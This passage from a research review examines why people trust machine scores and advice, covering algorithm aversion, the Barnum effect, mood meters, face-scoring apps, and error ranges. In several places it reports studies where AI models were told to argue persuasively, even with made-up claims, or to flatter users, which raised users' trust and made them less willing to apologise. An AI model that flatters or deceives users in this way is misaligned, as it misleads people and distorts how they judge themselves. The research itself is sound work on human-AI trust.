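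In Zhang's study, what students knew about the subject and the adviser mattered more than the label. The weight of advice was about 0.06 higher on subjects students felt uncomfortable with than on those they felt comfortable with. Students also relied more on advice when earlier advice had been more accurate, which they could judge because the survey showed the correct answer after every question.

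### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment even when an algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied it in *Algorithm Aversion* by asking participants to act as university admissions officers. Participants used eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

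In one of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants first saw a model's predictions for 15 students along with the true results. Others saw how their own predictions compared with the true results, saw both comparisons, or saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude from the five studies that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

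Logg and colleagues point out that participants in this study who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human, although the result is often cited as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Both teams' findings fit a pattern in which people start with more confidence in a machine and lose it when they see errors. Bogert and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, where half of the advice was double the true number. Bad advice reduced the weight of advice by 0.11 when it came from a crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from an algorithm.

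Users have to recognise a machine's mistakes, however, before they lose confidence in it. Someone looking at a photo of 50 people may doubt an estimate of 100, but they can't check a "femininity" score of 58 in the same way.

The type of task also matters, but whether it is objective or subjective doesn't explain all the results. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. Yet their own participants relied more on an algorithm to predict romantic attraction, which is also subjective, possibly because people know their own taste in films but not what someone else will find attractive. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of the research, similarly suggests that people may respond differently when they decide for others than when they decide for themselves. If so, a recruiter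 scoring strangers may be more receptive to a machine than someone choosing a film.

### What people learn without the right answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports experiments that show how much people depend on feedback to learn whom to trust. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

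The first experiment showed participants the correct answer after each conversation, and the second didn't. In both, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback. It was also a tougher test of the adviser, because the final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser was therefore always wrong on that question.

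| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Adopted the answer of an adviser that had always been right | Adopted the answer of an adviser that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, 48% of people gave up a correct answer they had been confident about when an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row argued against it, compared with 38% for the other adviser. That difference was not significant and could easily be chance.

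In a survey at the end of the second experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. The average was 3.0 for the reliable adviser and 4.0 for the unreliable one, so participants had some sense of the difference, but this didn't change how often they followed the advice. They relied on the adviser heavily from the first conversation, rather than starting out sceptical and coming to trust it later, and only evidence of errors reduced that reliance.

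These rates are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would achieve, because the researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. In the third experiment, across all conditions, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the model adopted its answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" with its answer. A chatbot that defends its score of 7.8 when a user objects might therefore be more persuasive than an app that only displays the number, although nobody in these experiments discussed a score of a person.

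In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%. That gap is weak evidence for an effect of the machine label, because the researchers called both "an advisor". Most people who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI, but its messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'. About half of the people who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest. The AI's advantage probably came mainly from how it argued.

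### Why scores of people rarely bring feedback

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why clear feedback on AI advice may be rare. People tend to ask about things they don't already know, so they can't easily spot mistakes. The outcome may arrive much later, have several causes or never become clear. All of these problems apply when an AI scores people. A recruiter may wait a year to learn whether a new employee is any good, and the answer will depend partly on the employee's manager and training. Someone who uses a face-scoring app has no outcome to check the score against.

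Hiring adds a problem, because employers see how the people they hire perform but not how the people they reject would have performed. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of them would do well. The employer hires the 20 with the highest scores from software that is no better than chance. On average, 14 of the 20 will do well, so the employer may conclude that the software was right 70% of the time. The employer never learns that about 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well.

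Even a careful employer would need many hires to learn whether the software helps. Suppose it raised the success rate of hires from 70% to 80%, and the employer already knew that the rate without it was 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test, the employer would need the results of about 150 hires, which a small firm might not make in a decade.

When a task has no clear right answers, people can come to misjudge how well a system performs. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review the output of systems whose accuracy stayed constant. One system located objects in images, where a box is clearly in the right place or not, and its users thought it became less accurate over time. Another picked out the words that best indicated a text's topic, which is partly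 a matter of opinion, and its users thought it became more accurate. A recruiter who thinks a scoring tool has improved over the past year may be making the same mistake.

### Using machine scores to judge other people

A recruiter's reliance on a score also depends on what she has heard about its accuracy. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025), the economist Jason Collins discusses two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers had data about each student and a prediction from an AI model. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples that fit that figure. In the first experiment's main task, the model was right only 58% of the time, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions.

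Workers who had 25 seconds per student were less likely to follow the reversed predictions than those who had less time, although the difference was barely significant. In the second experiment, the model was about 60% accurate. Workers with the model did better than those without it on the students it got right but worse on the ones it got wrong, and the groups performed about equally well overall.

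Rastogi and colleagues saw the workers' reliance on wrong predictions as a bias. Collins objects that anyone with good reason to think an adviser is 85% accurate should usually follow it, even though this inevitably means following some of its errors. He is right that the workers reasoned sensibly from what they knew. They still relied on the model more than its real accuracy justified, but mainly because of the false claim about its accuracy. The same could be true of an employer who buys a hiring tool based on a vendor's figures.

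Putting a human in charge of the final decision does not reliably fix the problem. Collins cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually performed worse than the better of the two alone. People can lower accuracy by overriding a good model as well as by following a bad one. In the final experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than members of the public did, which lowered their accuracy. The same reluctance would have helped them if the advice had been worthless, so professionals' ability to tell good advice from bad matters more than their general willingness to trust machines.

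People may also object to a machine's judgment of a person on grounds other than accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues list older explanations for algorithm aversion, including that algorithms are dehumanising and cannot properly consider an individual, but note that most of these rested on anecdotes.

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants profiles of loan applicants with assessments of whether each would repay, attributed to either a statistical model or a human analyst. Participants judged the model less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret, even though the assessments were identical. The difference appeared after they saw a single mistake, and it grew when the mistakes were biased against women. Participants rated a biased human about the same as an unbiased model.

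This is compatible with the experiments in which people relied more on algorithms, because the studies measured different things. Mok and colleagues asked participants for their opinions of an assessment, while Logg and Bogert measured how far people moved their own estimates. Stated trust and reliance can differ, as in the cockpit experiment. A recruiter could sincerely object to reducing a candidate to 82.4 and still raise her own score for the candidate from 60 to 75.

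## Why do people accept machine scores of themselves?

People usually have better evidence about their own moods or habits than an app can get from a photo or a few paragraphs of text. Yet they often accept a machine's account of them, even when researchers have made the account up. They believe flattering accounts more readily, excuse a machine's mistakes and sometimes assume that it can detect things they can't. They also have little to check a score against, which makes these errors hard to correct. It is still uncertain whether adding a decimal place makes people more likely to accept a score.

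### The Barnum effect

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a general description as an accurate account of oneself. Forer (1949) reported the classic demonstration in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, using the 39 students in his introductory psychology class.

The students filled in Forer's questionnaire about such things as their hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at newsstands. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the questionnaire 4.31 on average for how well it revealed personality, and the sketch 4.26 for how well it described them. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. When Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every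 student raised a hand.

The students were probably right about most of the statements, and 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Their mistake was to treat this agreement as evidence that the questionnaire worked. A worthless questionnaire that gave everyone this statement would still get agreement from 97% of them, compared with 100% for a perfect questionnaire. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, so a student's agreement is almost no evidence that the questionnaire works. Agreement with a statement that fits only one person in ten would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of up to 10.

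Forer used "personal validation" to mean checking a test by asking the people it describes. He had recently met a nightclub graphologist who cited his clients' agreement with his handwriting readings as proof that his method worked. A user who leaves a five-star review because a personality app "got me exactly right" offers the same kind of proof.

The students' opinion of the questionnaire depended little on how many statements they accepted. The most critical student accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that minimal agreement was enough to make people approve of the whole instrument.

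The effect also appears in a much larger and more recent sample. Gonthier and Thomassin (2024), in *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, gave a brief fake test online to 2,269 psychology students before their first course on measurement. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists. The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test* gives the average rating as 3.59 on a scale from 0 to 5. It adds that the researchers had described the test to students as "validated" and "state-of-the-art", so some of the students' trust may have been in their teachers.

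An invented profile can seem more accurate than a real one. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, describe an experiment by Harris and Greene (1984) that compared a Barnum profile with results from an established personality inventory. Participants rated the Barnum profile as more accurate, but when the researchers asked directly, they recognized that it was less individual and would also fit other people. Most apps have no reason to ask users whether a profile would fit someone else.

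### Profiles, mood meters and predictions

Warshaw and colleagues (2015), in *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?*, interviewed 18 volunteers about a working system that inferred their personality and values from their social media posts, without a questionnaire. The system ranked each user on each trait from 0 to 100 relative to other people, according to *You Are What You Post*, a report in the California newspaper Good Times. The researchers then showed users a paragraph about their most distinctive traits, and 17 of the 18 agreed that the system had captured their personality well.

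People may have been right to agree with the profile, since the system used what they had written. But *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2018) reports that they hesitated to correct it even when they thought it was wrong or unflattering. One participant remarked, "that's who the system says I am". Warshaw and colleagues report that users felt unqualified to make significant changes because they trusted the "expert" algorithm.

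Springer and colleagues tested a system that did not assess its users at all. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. The researchers told participants that a gauge above the text box, called the E-meter, showed how an intelligent algorithm was interpreting their feelings. The gauge actually moved a small, random amount after each word of more than four letters, so it drifted slowly towards positive or negative.

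The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". The pilot was small and had no comparison group, and four of the participants were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system between their sessions. Some of the gauge's readings must also have been right by chance. If it was equally likely to drift either way, it would have drifted in the right direction for about half of the people who had clearly had a good or bad few days. Still, a median above the midpoint suggests that some participants excused its errors.

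People can also accept a written verdict on themselves when it is credited to an algorithm. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, researchers first gave all participants the same vague personality report so that they would take a fictitious algorithm seriously. On average, participants rated the algorithm's accuracy 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the machine studies that randomly assigned people good or bad news about themselves. In it, 238 people answered questions about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game. Each person then received invented predictions about their future investing, attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half got positive predictions and half got negative ones. Participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7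 for validity, reliability, usefulness and how personal it seemed.

In the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant rated a positive AI prediction 5.10 for validity, even though the prediction wasn't based on anything the participant had done.

### Flattery raises acceptance but isn't necessary

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, participants rated negative predictions 1.19 points less valid than positive ones (95% interval 0.85 to 1.53). That would put the typical participant's rating of a negative AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the midpoint. The gap did not differ significantly between AI, astrology and personality psychology, so it was not specific to machines. Lee's thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), reports that people also found positive predictions more personal, reliable and useful.

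Random assignment makes this good evidence that the tone of a prediction affects belief, but vanity may not be the only reason. Someone who thinks she is a sensible investor has grounds to doubt a prediction that she will invest badly, whether or not it hurts her feelings. Most of the older studies found that people accepted favourable profiles more readily, but Dickson and Kelly raise the similar problem that making a description less favourable can also make it true of fewer people.

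Forer's results show that people will accept unflattering statements too. The table lists some of his statements and how many students marked each one as true.

| Statement about the student | Flattering? | Marked true, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to be self-critical | No | 38 |
| Sometimes has serious doubts about decisions | No | 38 |
| Seems disciplined but feels insecure | Partly | 35 |
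| Thinks independently and wants proof | Yes | 34 |
| Has a lot of unused ability | Yes | 23 |
| Has had problems with sexual adjustment | No | 18 |
| Has some unrealistic aspirations | No | 12 |

Students accepted the statements about self-criticism and doubt more often than the one about unused ability. Whether a trait was flattering seems to have mattered less than how common it was or how easily people could recall an example of it.

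Flattery can also make people trust the source more, as research on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in AI models shows. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable. On a scale from 0 to 7, users of the agreeing version trusted its competence 0.43 points more and its morality 0.45 points more. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

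Because the other version was told to disagree, the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from participants liking agreement and how much from them disliking criticism. It also didn't involve scores. But some participants described the agreeing AI as "objective" and "fair", and such comments were about equally common for both versions. A user's impression that an AI is objective therefore does little to help them tell an assessment from a compliment. This matters for face scores because chatbots tend to rate faces higher than people do.

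### How people excuse a machine's misses

Several people in the mood-meter study tested the gauge by typing emotional words. One participant saw it rise after "father" and again after "trust", and concluded that it associated both with good feelings. If each word had an even chance of moving the gauge up or down, two confirmations in a row would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and five in a row only about 3% of the time. A slightly longer test would therefore usually have shown that the gauge moved at random, if the user counted the misses.

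Participants often explained away the algorithm's errors. One person whose mood did not match the gauge wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another noted that the reading was wrong about one of three events but called it "rather accurate" because the other two had been positive. Springer and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest. The participants' initial belief came from the researchers, who had told them the algorithm was intelligent.

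Expectations also affect how accurate people think a working system is. Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied one that detected emotion in writing. Showing people more about how it worked made it seem more accurate to some and less accurate to others. The researchers traced this difference to whether the system's predictions matched what people expected.

Users of face-scoring apps can also check selectively by taking more selfies. Suppose the fifteen-year-old takes five with the hypothetical app from earlier, whose scores have a standard error of 0.95 points. If his scores average 6.3 in the long run, his best of five will typically be about 1.1 points higher, or 7.4. (The expected maximum of five draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard errors above its mean.) If he blames bad lighting for the other four and remembers the 7.4, he will come away with too high a score even though the app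 doesn't inflate its scores.

If people accepted invented verdicts mainly because they checked carelessly, more analytic thinkers should be harder to fool. Lee and colleagues tested this with a combined measure of how well people resist wrong intuitive answers and how much they enjoy thinking. For each extra point on this measure, people rated the validity of AI predictions 0.13 points higher (95% interval −0.01 to 0.26, p = 0.065). The result was not significant, but the interval includes almost no values that would mean analytic thinkers gave lower ratings. But the predictions concerned future behaviour, so even a careful thinker had little to check. Analytic thinking might help more with a mood meter, which a user can test by entering another ten words.

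### Belief that the machine sees deeper

Some people trust a machine over their own experience because they think it has access to something they don't. Three of the 12 mood-meter participants wrote as if the gauge could detect real feelings that their words didn't show. One of them said the text alone should have produced a nearly neutral reading, but connected the gauge's more negative reading with having had an emotionally challenging week. People who believe this can find a wrong reading especially perceptive.

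Some people believe that machines have special insight into them, but this belief is far from universal. For *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, Grill and Andalibi (2022) interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions. Some argued that the software must be accurate because it was AI. Others doubted that any technology could observe a person's inner emotions, or said that emotions depend too much on the situation for software to infer them.

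Older experiments suggest that a computer adds little to the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly found no clear difference in acceptance between profiles that people thought a computer had scored and profiles they thought a person had scored. Baillargeon and Danis (1984) expected people to accept unfavourable feedback more readily from a computer because of its prestige, but found no evidence for this. Dickson and Kelly report that people did accept such feedback more readily from humans of high status. These experiments used printouts at a time when few people had used a computer, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that can discuss the user's objections.

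Newer evidence suggests that people accept machine scores because of scientific authority in general. In Lee and colleagues' study, people rated astrology's predictions 0.66 points less valid than AI's, but rated personality psychology's about as valid as AI's. People who believed the astrology predictions more also tended to believe the AI predictions more. Some of that link may come from people who rate everything highly, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that users see AI as the rational alternative to a horoscope.

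Users have better reason to think a machine has information they lack when it measures something they can't perceive. A wristband can detect changes in sweating that its wearer doesn't notice, while a face-scoring app uses only a photo that the user can also see.

### Nothing to check the number against

Forer thought that people accept general descriptions because they lack a "quantitative frame of reference". Almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree, so people differ mainly in how much of each they have. A student may know that she worries without knowing whether she worries more than her classmates. Dickson and Kelly similarly defend people who accept Barnum statements, arguing that the statements often fit and that people have nothing else to compare them with.

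A numerical score such as "neuroticism: 73" only appears to solve this problem. It states an amount, but the user still lacks the frame of reference needed to judge whether 73 is right. Suppose a woman knows she is fairly organised and would accept any conscientiousness score between 50 and 85 out of 100. A random score from 0 to 100 would fall in that range about 35% of the time. If the app gave only scores between 40 and 90, that would rise to about 70%. A score such as 7 out of 10 can therefore work like a Barnum statement, because many people could receive it and see no reason to object.

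If this reasoning is right, people should be better judges of a verdict about themselves when they have a standard to compare it with. Two experiments by Greene, Harris and Macon, described by Dickson and Kelly, offer some support. Students tried to tell their real test results from a version with the scores reversed. In the second experiment, second-year students could do this for both personality and aptitudes, but they were significantly more aware of their intellectual strengths and weaknesses than of their personal characteristics. This may be because students have years of school marks to compare with their classmates' but no marks for traits such as agreeableness, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

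Knowing about tests may also help. In another study by Greene, students in a senior class for psychology majors rated Barnum profiles less favourably than students in a less advanced class. The senior students had probably learned to ask how many other people a description would fit. Lee and colleagues measured a general thinking style instead, which may be one reason they found no protection.

The lack of a standard to check a score against explains why people don't reject it, but not why they believe it, since someone with no evidence either way could remain undecided. Flattery, selective checking or the machine's authority may give them a reason to believe the score, and without a standard they can't easily discover that the reason was a bad one. People can more readily reject a false claim about themselves when it is easy to check. Dickson and Kelly point out that most people would not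 accept that they have one brown eye and one grey eye.

### What a false verdict can change

Accepting an assessment can change how people describe themselves. Dickson and Kelly report a 1974 experiment in which people received an astrological profile describing them as either high or low in dominance and liking for change. They then answered items from a personality questionnaire, and those given the "high" profile rated themselves significantly higher on these traits. It is not clear whether they also behaved differently. They may only have given answers consistent with what they had just read.

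This also makes personality scores harder to validate. If people see an AI's score before they fill in a questionnaire, the score will influence their answers and so match them more closely than it should.

Feedback from a sensor can alter how people interpret their emotions. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) showed 64 participants data on the electrical activity of their skin, which changes with sweating. The system described the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or did not describe it at all. The descriptions significantly influenced which emotions people thought they had felt. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had information they lacked.

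The sensor was real, so the participants were right that it had measured something. But the emotional label was unsupported, since people sweat when they are excited as well as when they are anxious. More exact skin readings would not have shown which label was right. In a separate survey of 188 people, Hollis and colleagues found that many expected such systems to measure their emotional experience objectively.

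Springer and colleagues cite an experiment by Costa and colleagues (2016) in which false feedback about stress affected how stressful people found a difficult task. The feedback changed people's experience of the task as well as their description of it. False feedback could therefore help someone, for example by calming them before an exam, but it would still misinform them about their body.

A sleep score could plausibly work the same way. Someone who wakes up feeling fine and sees a 58 out of 100 may start to notice every yawn and decide he is tired. By evening, he may think the score was right. This is an inference from the studies of emotion. An invented score would not give him the physical effects of a bad night.

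Agreement from an AI can also affect how people see their own conduct. In the live conversations studied by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to the version that agreed with them rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who talked to the version that disagreed. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. The researchers measured this willingness immediately after a single conversation, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later failed to apologise.

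The effects may be smaller in ordinary use. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analysed 1,045 social media posts about using chatbots as fortune-tellers and interviewed 20 users. About 61% of the posts were positive and 6% were negative. The researchers found signs of the Barnum effect and confirmation bias. But the interviewees used the chatbots more for emotional support than for accurate predictions, and the results rarely changed their initial beliefs or decisions, though some reported shifts in mindset or small changes in behaviour.

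The effect of appearance scores on teenagers is less clear. The 21-year-old's reaction to her "femininity" score is one adult's account, and the psychologist's warning about an AI's "4" is an expert's concern. The mood experiments make harm plausible because they show that feedback can change how people see themselves, but they did not measure body image. A single session is also weak evidence of what happens to a teenager who checks his score every day.

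A survey would not settle whether these apps worsen teenagers' body image, because teenagers who are already unhappy with their looks may be more likely to use them. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning existing users to take a break from the app or use a version without scores, then comparing their body image a month later. Both methods avoid giving teenagers invented low scores for their faces.

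### Would fewer digits make a difference?

None of these studies varied the number of digits in a machine's score of a participant. Forer's students read sentences, the mood meter was a gauge, and Warshaw and colleagues showed users a paragraph instead of the underlying percentiles. The closest evidence is from the experiments described earlier on imagined cancer risks and task performance, which did not clearly show that people believe exact figures about themselves more than round ones.

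These studies show that people accept verdicts on themselves even when the verdicts contain no numbers. An app that rounded 7.3 to 7, or replaced it with "quite attractive", would therefore still benefit from flattery and selective checking. Its verdict might even become harder to dispute, because a vaguer verdict fits more people.

Extra digits could make people more or less likely to accept a score. They might strengthen the impression that the score comes from an instrument that detects more than the user can, as they do for some people with other kinds of numbers. In principle, they also make a score easier to reject, because 7.3 excludes more possible values than "about 7". But a user who can't tell a 6 from an 8 can't use that precision to check the score, so the extra digits may make it seem measured without helping him catch a mistake.

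An experiment could separate these possibilities without inventing any scores. Researchers could have a model rate each participant's photo or writing sample, then randomly show the result as "7" or "7.3". Rounding would raise some people's scores and lower others', so the two groups' averages should be about the same. Participants would rate themselves before and after seeing the score and say how accurate they thought it was. Comparing a score for attractiveness with one for honesty would show whether the decimal matters more when users can't check the trait.

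The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with a standard test, researchers need roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

If accuracy ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a difference of 1.19 points, like the one between positive and negative predictions, would take about 25 people per group. Adding a decimal place might shift ratings by only 0.2 points, which would take about 880 people per group to detect. A study with a few dozen participants could therefore detect the effect of flattery but miss the effect of the decimal place.

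## Do error ranges, confidence figures and warnings correct misplaced trust?

Error ranges and confidence figures can help people decide how far to rely on an imprecise measurement. They do little to reveal that a score measures nothing, and can even make such a score more persuasive. Warnings in words lower trust more, but in the best experiment on chatbots, where participants could look up the right answers, the warnings removed only about half of the harm from wrong ones.

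### Two kinds of doubt

Someone who gets a score can accept that the app measures the trait but doubt the score's exact value, thinking their true score could be a little higher or lower. They can also doubt the score's validity, thinking the number may not measure the trait at all.

Suppose an app tells a man "honesty: 7.3 ± 0.4", where 0.4 is a 95% margin of error. He will probably read this as

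a 95% chance that his honesty is between 6.9 and 7.7

An error range around an app's honesty score shows that the exact value is uncertain. But the range makes sense only if the person being rated has some level of honesty on this scale and the app has information about it, so giving a range still assumes that the score is valid.

The formula for the best weight of advice shows how much this can mislead him. Suppose his own estimate of his honesty has an error variance of 1. A margin of 0.4 implies that the app's error variance is (0.4 / 1.96)², or about 0.04. If he believes the margin, he should give the app's score a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.04), or about 0.96. With a margin of 1.9, the weight would be about 0.52. Both weights are sensible if the app measures honesty. If it doesn't, the right weight is 0, and a narrow margin leads him to overweight the score by more than a wide one does.

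A range could express doubt about validity if developers compared the app's scores with a record of people's conduct. If they found no relationship, the correct range for each user would be the range for everybody. With an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, every user would get 6 ± 2.9, which would be honest but useless. Developers can't calculate such a range if they have only rerun the app on the same photos, and nobody can calculate one for an undefined trait such as "femininity".

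### How much trust a range costs

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public distrust them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with four online experiments involving 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website involving 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop with the range was not statistically significant.

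Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and an explicit verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. This means a randomly chosen reader who saw only the figure would trust it more than one who saw a range about 54% of the time, and more than one who saw the verbal warning about 65% of the time. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the numbers. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for COVID-19 statistics in a survey experiment with 10,519 people.

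Readers also paid little attention to how wide the range was. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its width, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. In another experiment, an article said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Including this wide range lowered trust in the number by only 0.10 points.

The BBC article reported that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Some readers were also told that the new figure could be between 3.7% and 4.1%, so the rise might not have happened. They considered the figure slightly less certain, but did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less.

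Adding "estimated" or "around" to a number did not make it seem less certain, so an app that labels its result an "estimated score" probably conveys little doubt. The "±" format significantly reduced trust in one experiment but not in another.

These results are reassuring for official statistics, because statisticians can be open about uncertainty with little loss of trust, and the public is right to keep trusting figures that count real people. If readers respond the same way to an AI's score for a person's honesty, adding a range will leave most of their misplaced trust intact. However, none of these experiments involved scores of the participants themselves, and the BBC's readers had good reason to trust the statisticians.

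People differ in what they infer from a range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

### Ranges can make advice more persuasive

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people used advice to forecast uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not dislike advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to choose the one who gave uncertain advice. However, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added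 "probably".

These studies measured people's opinions of advice and advisers. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 further studies with 17,615 people to test whether people follow such advice (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*). Most participants predicted the results of sports matches, then saw a statistical model's prediction. For example, some were told that the model's best guess was 45 total points in an American football game, while others were also told that there was a 75% chance the total would be between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether their own prediction or the model's would determine their bonus.

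In the ten sports studies, adding a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's prediction over their own. The effect was small but in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies. It appeared whether or not people had seen the adviser's past results, and with both good and poor advice, so a range did not help people tell good advice from bad. The poor advice in two of the baseball studies included random predictions, which were less accurate than the participants' own.

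Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may use a range to check their own estimates. Someone whose estimate falls outside the range may conclude that he is wrong. This is reasonable when the forecast is good. But a boy who rates his own face a 5 and gets "6.3 ± 0.4" from an app could likewise treat the range as proof that he has misjudged himself.

### Confidence figures and calibration

Some systems report a confidence figure, such as "malignant: 90%", instead of a range. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right:

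of all the statements made with confidence c, a share c should be true

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with rain forecasts. If a well-calibrated model gives an 80% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 80% of them. Neural networks are often overconfident, so it might rain on only 70% of the days when a model gives a 90% chance.

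Developers can correct a model's inaccurate probabilities by comparing its past predictions with what happened and adjusting its figures. Nizri and colleagues reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8 for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loan repayments.

They then tested whether better figures changed people's decisions. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw predictions for 20 days each and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration alone was not enough to bring their decisions closer to the predictions. The researchers attribute this to the way people interpret probabilities. In the formula they used, if p is the stated probability, people act as if it were

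w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.71 for Americans. By this formula, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%.

The researchers therefore exaggerated the calibrated figures to offset this tendency, so that an 80% chance might appear as 90%. Participants' decisions then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with any other version, for both rain and loans. But the displayed figures were no longer calibrated, since events labelled 90% would happen only about 80% of the time. Participants' stated trust was about the same whichever version they saw, so reliance again changed without a matching change in trust.

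Experts respond to confidence figures too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 US clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images, first alone and then with an AI that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores increased the clinicians' trust but led them to rely on the AI too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them more cautious and slower. The sample was small, and everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparisons. Still, the results suggest that trust rises and falls with the confidence figure shown, so whether the figure helps depends on how accurate it is.

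Nobody can check whether many of the scores that AI gives people are right. Developers need to know whether it rained to calibrate a rain forecast, and how applicants performed to calibrate a hiring score. If an app shows 92% confidence that someone's femininity is 58, there is no outcome to check this against, so both numbers are unsupported.

Developers could calibrate a trustworthiness score against a panel's ratings, but "trustworthy: 90% confidence" would then be accurate only as a prediction that the panel would rate the person trustworthy.

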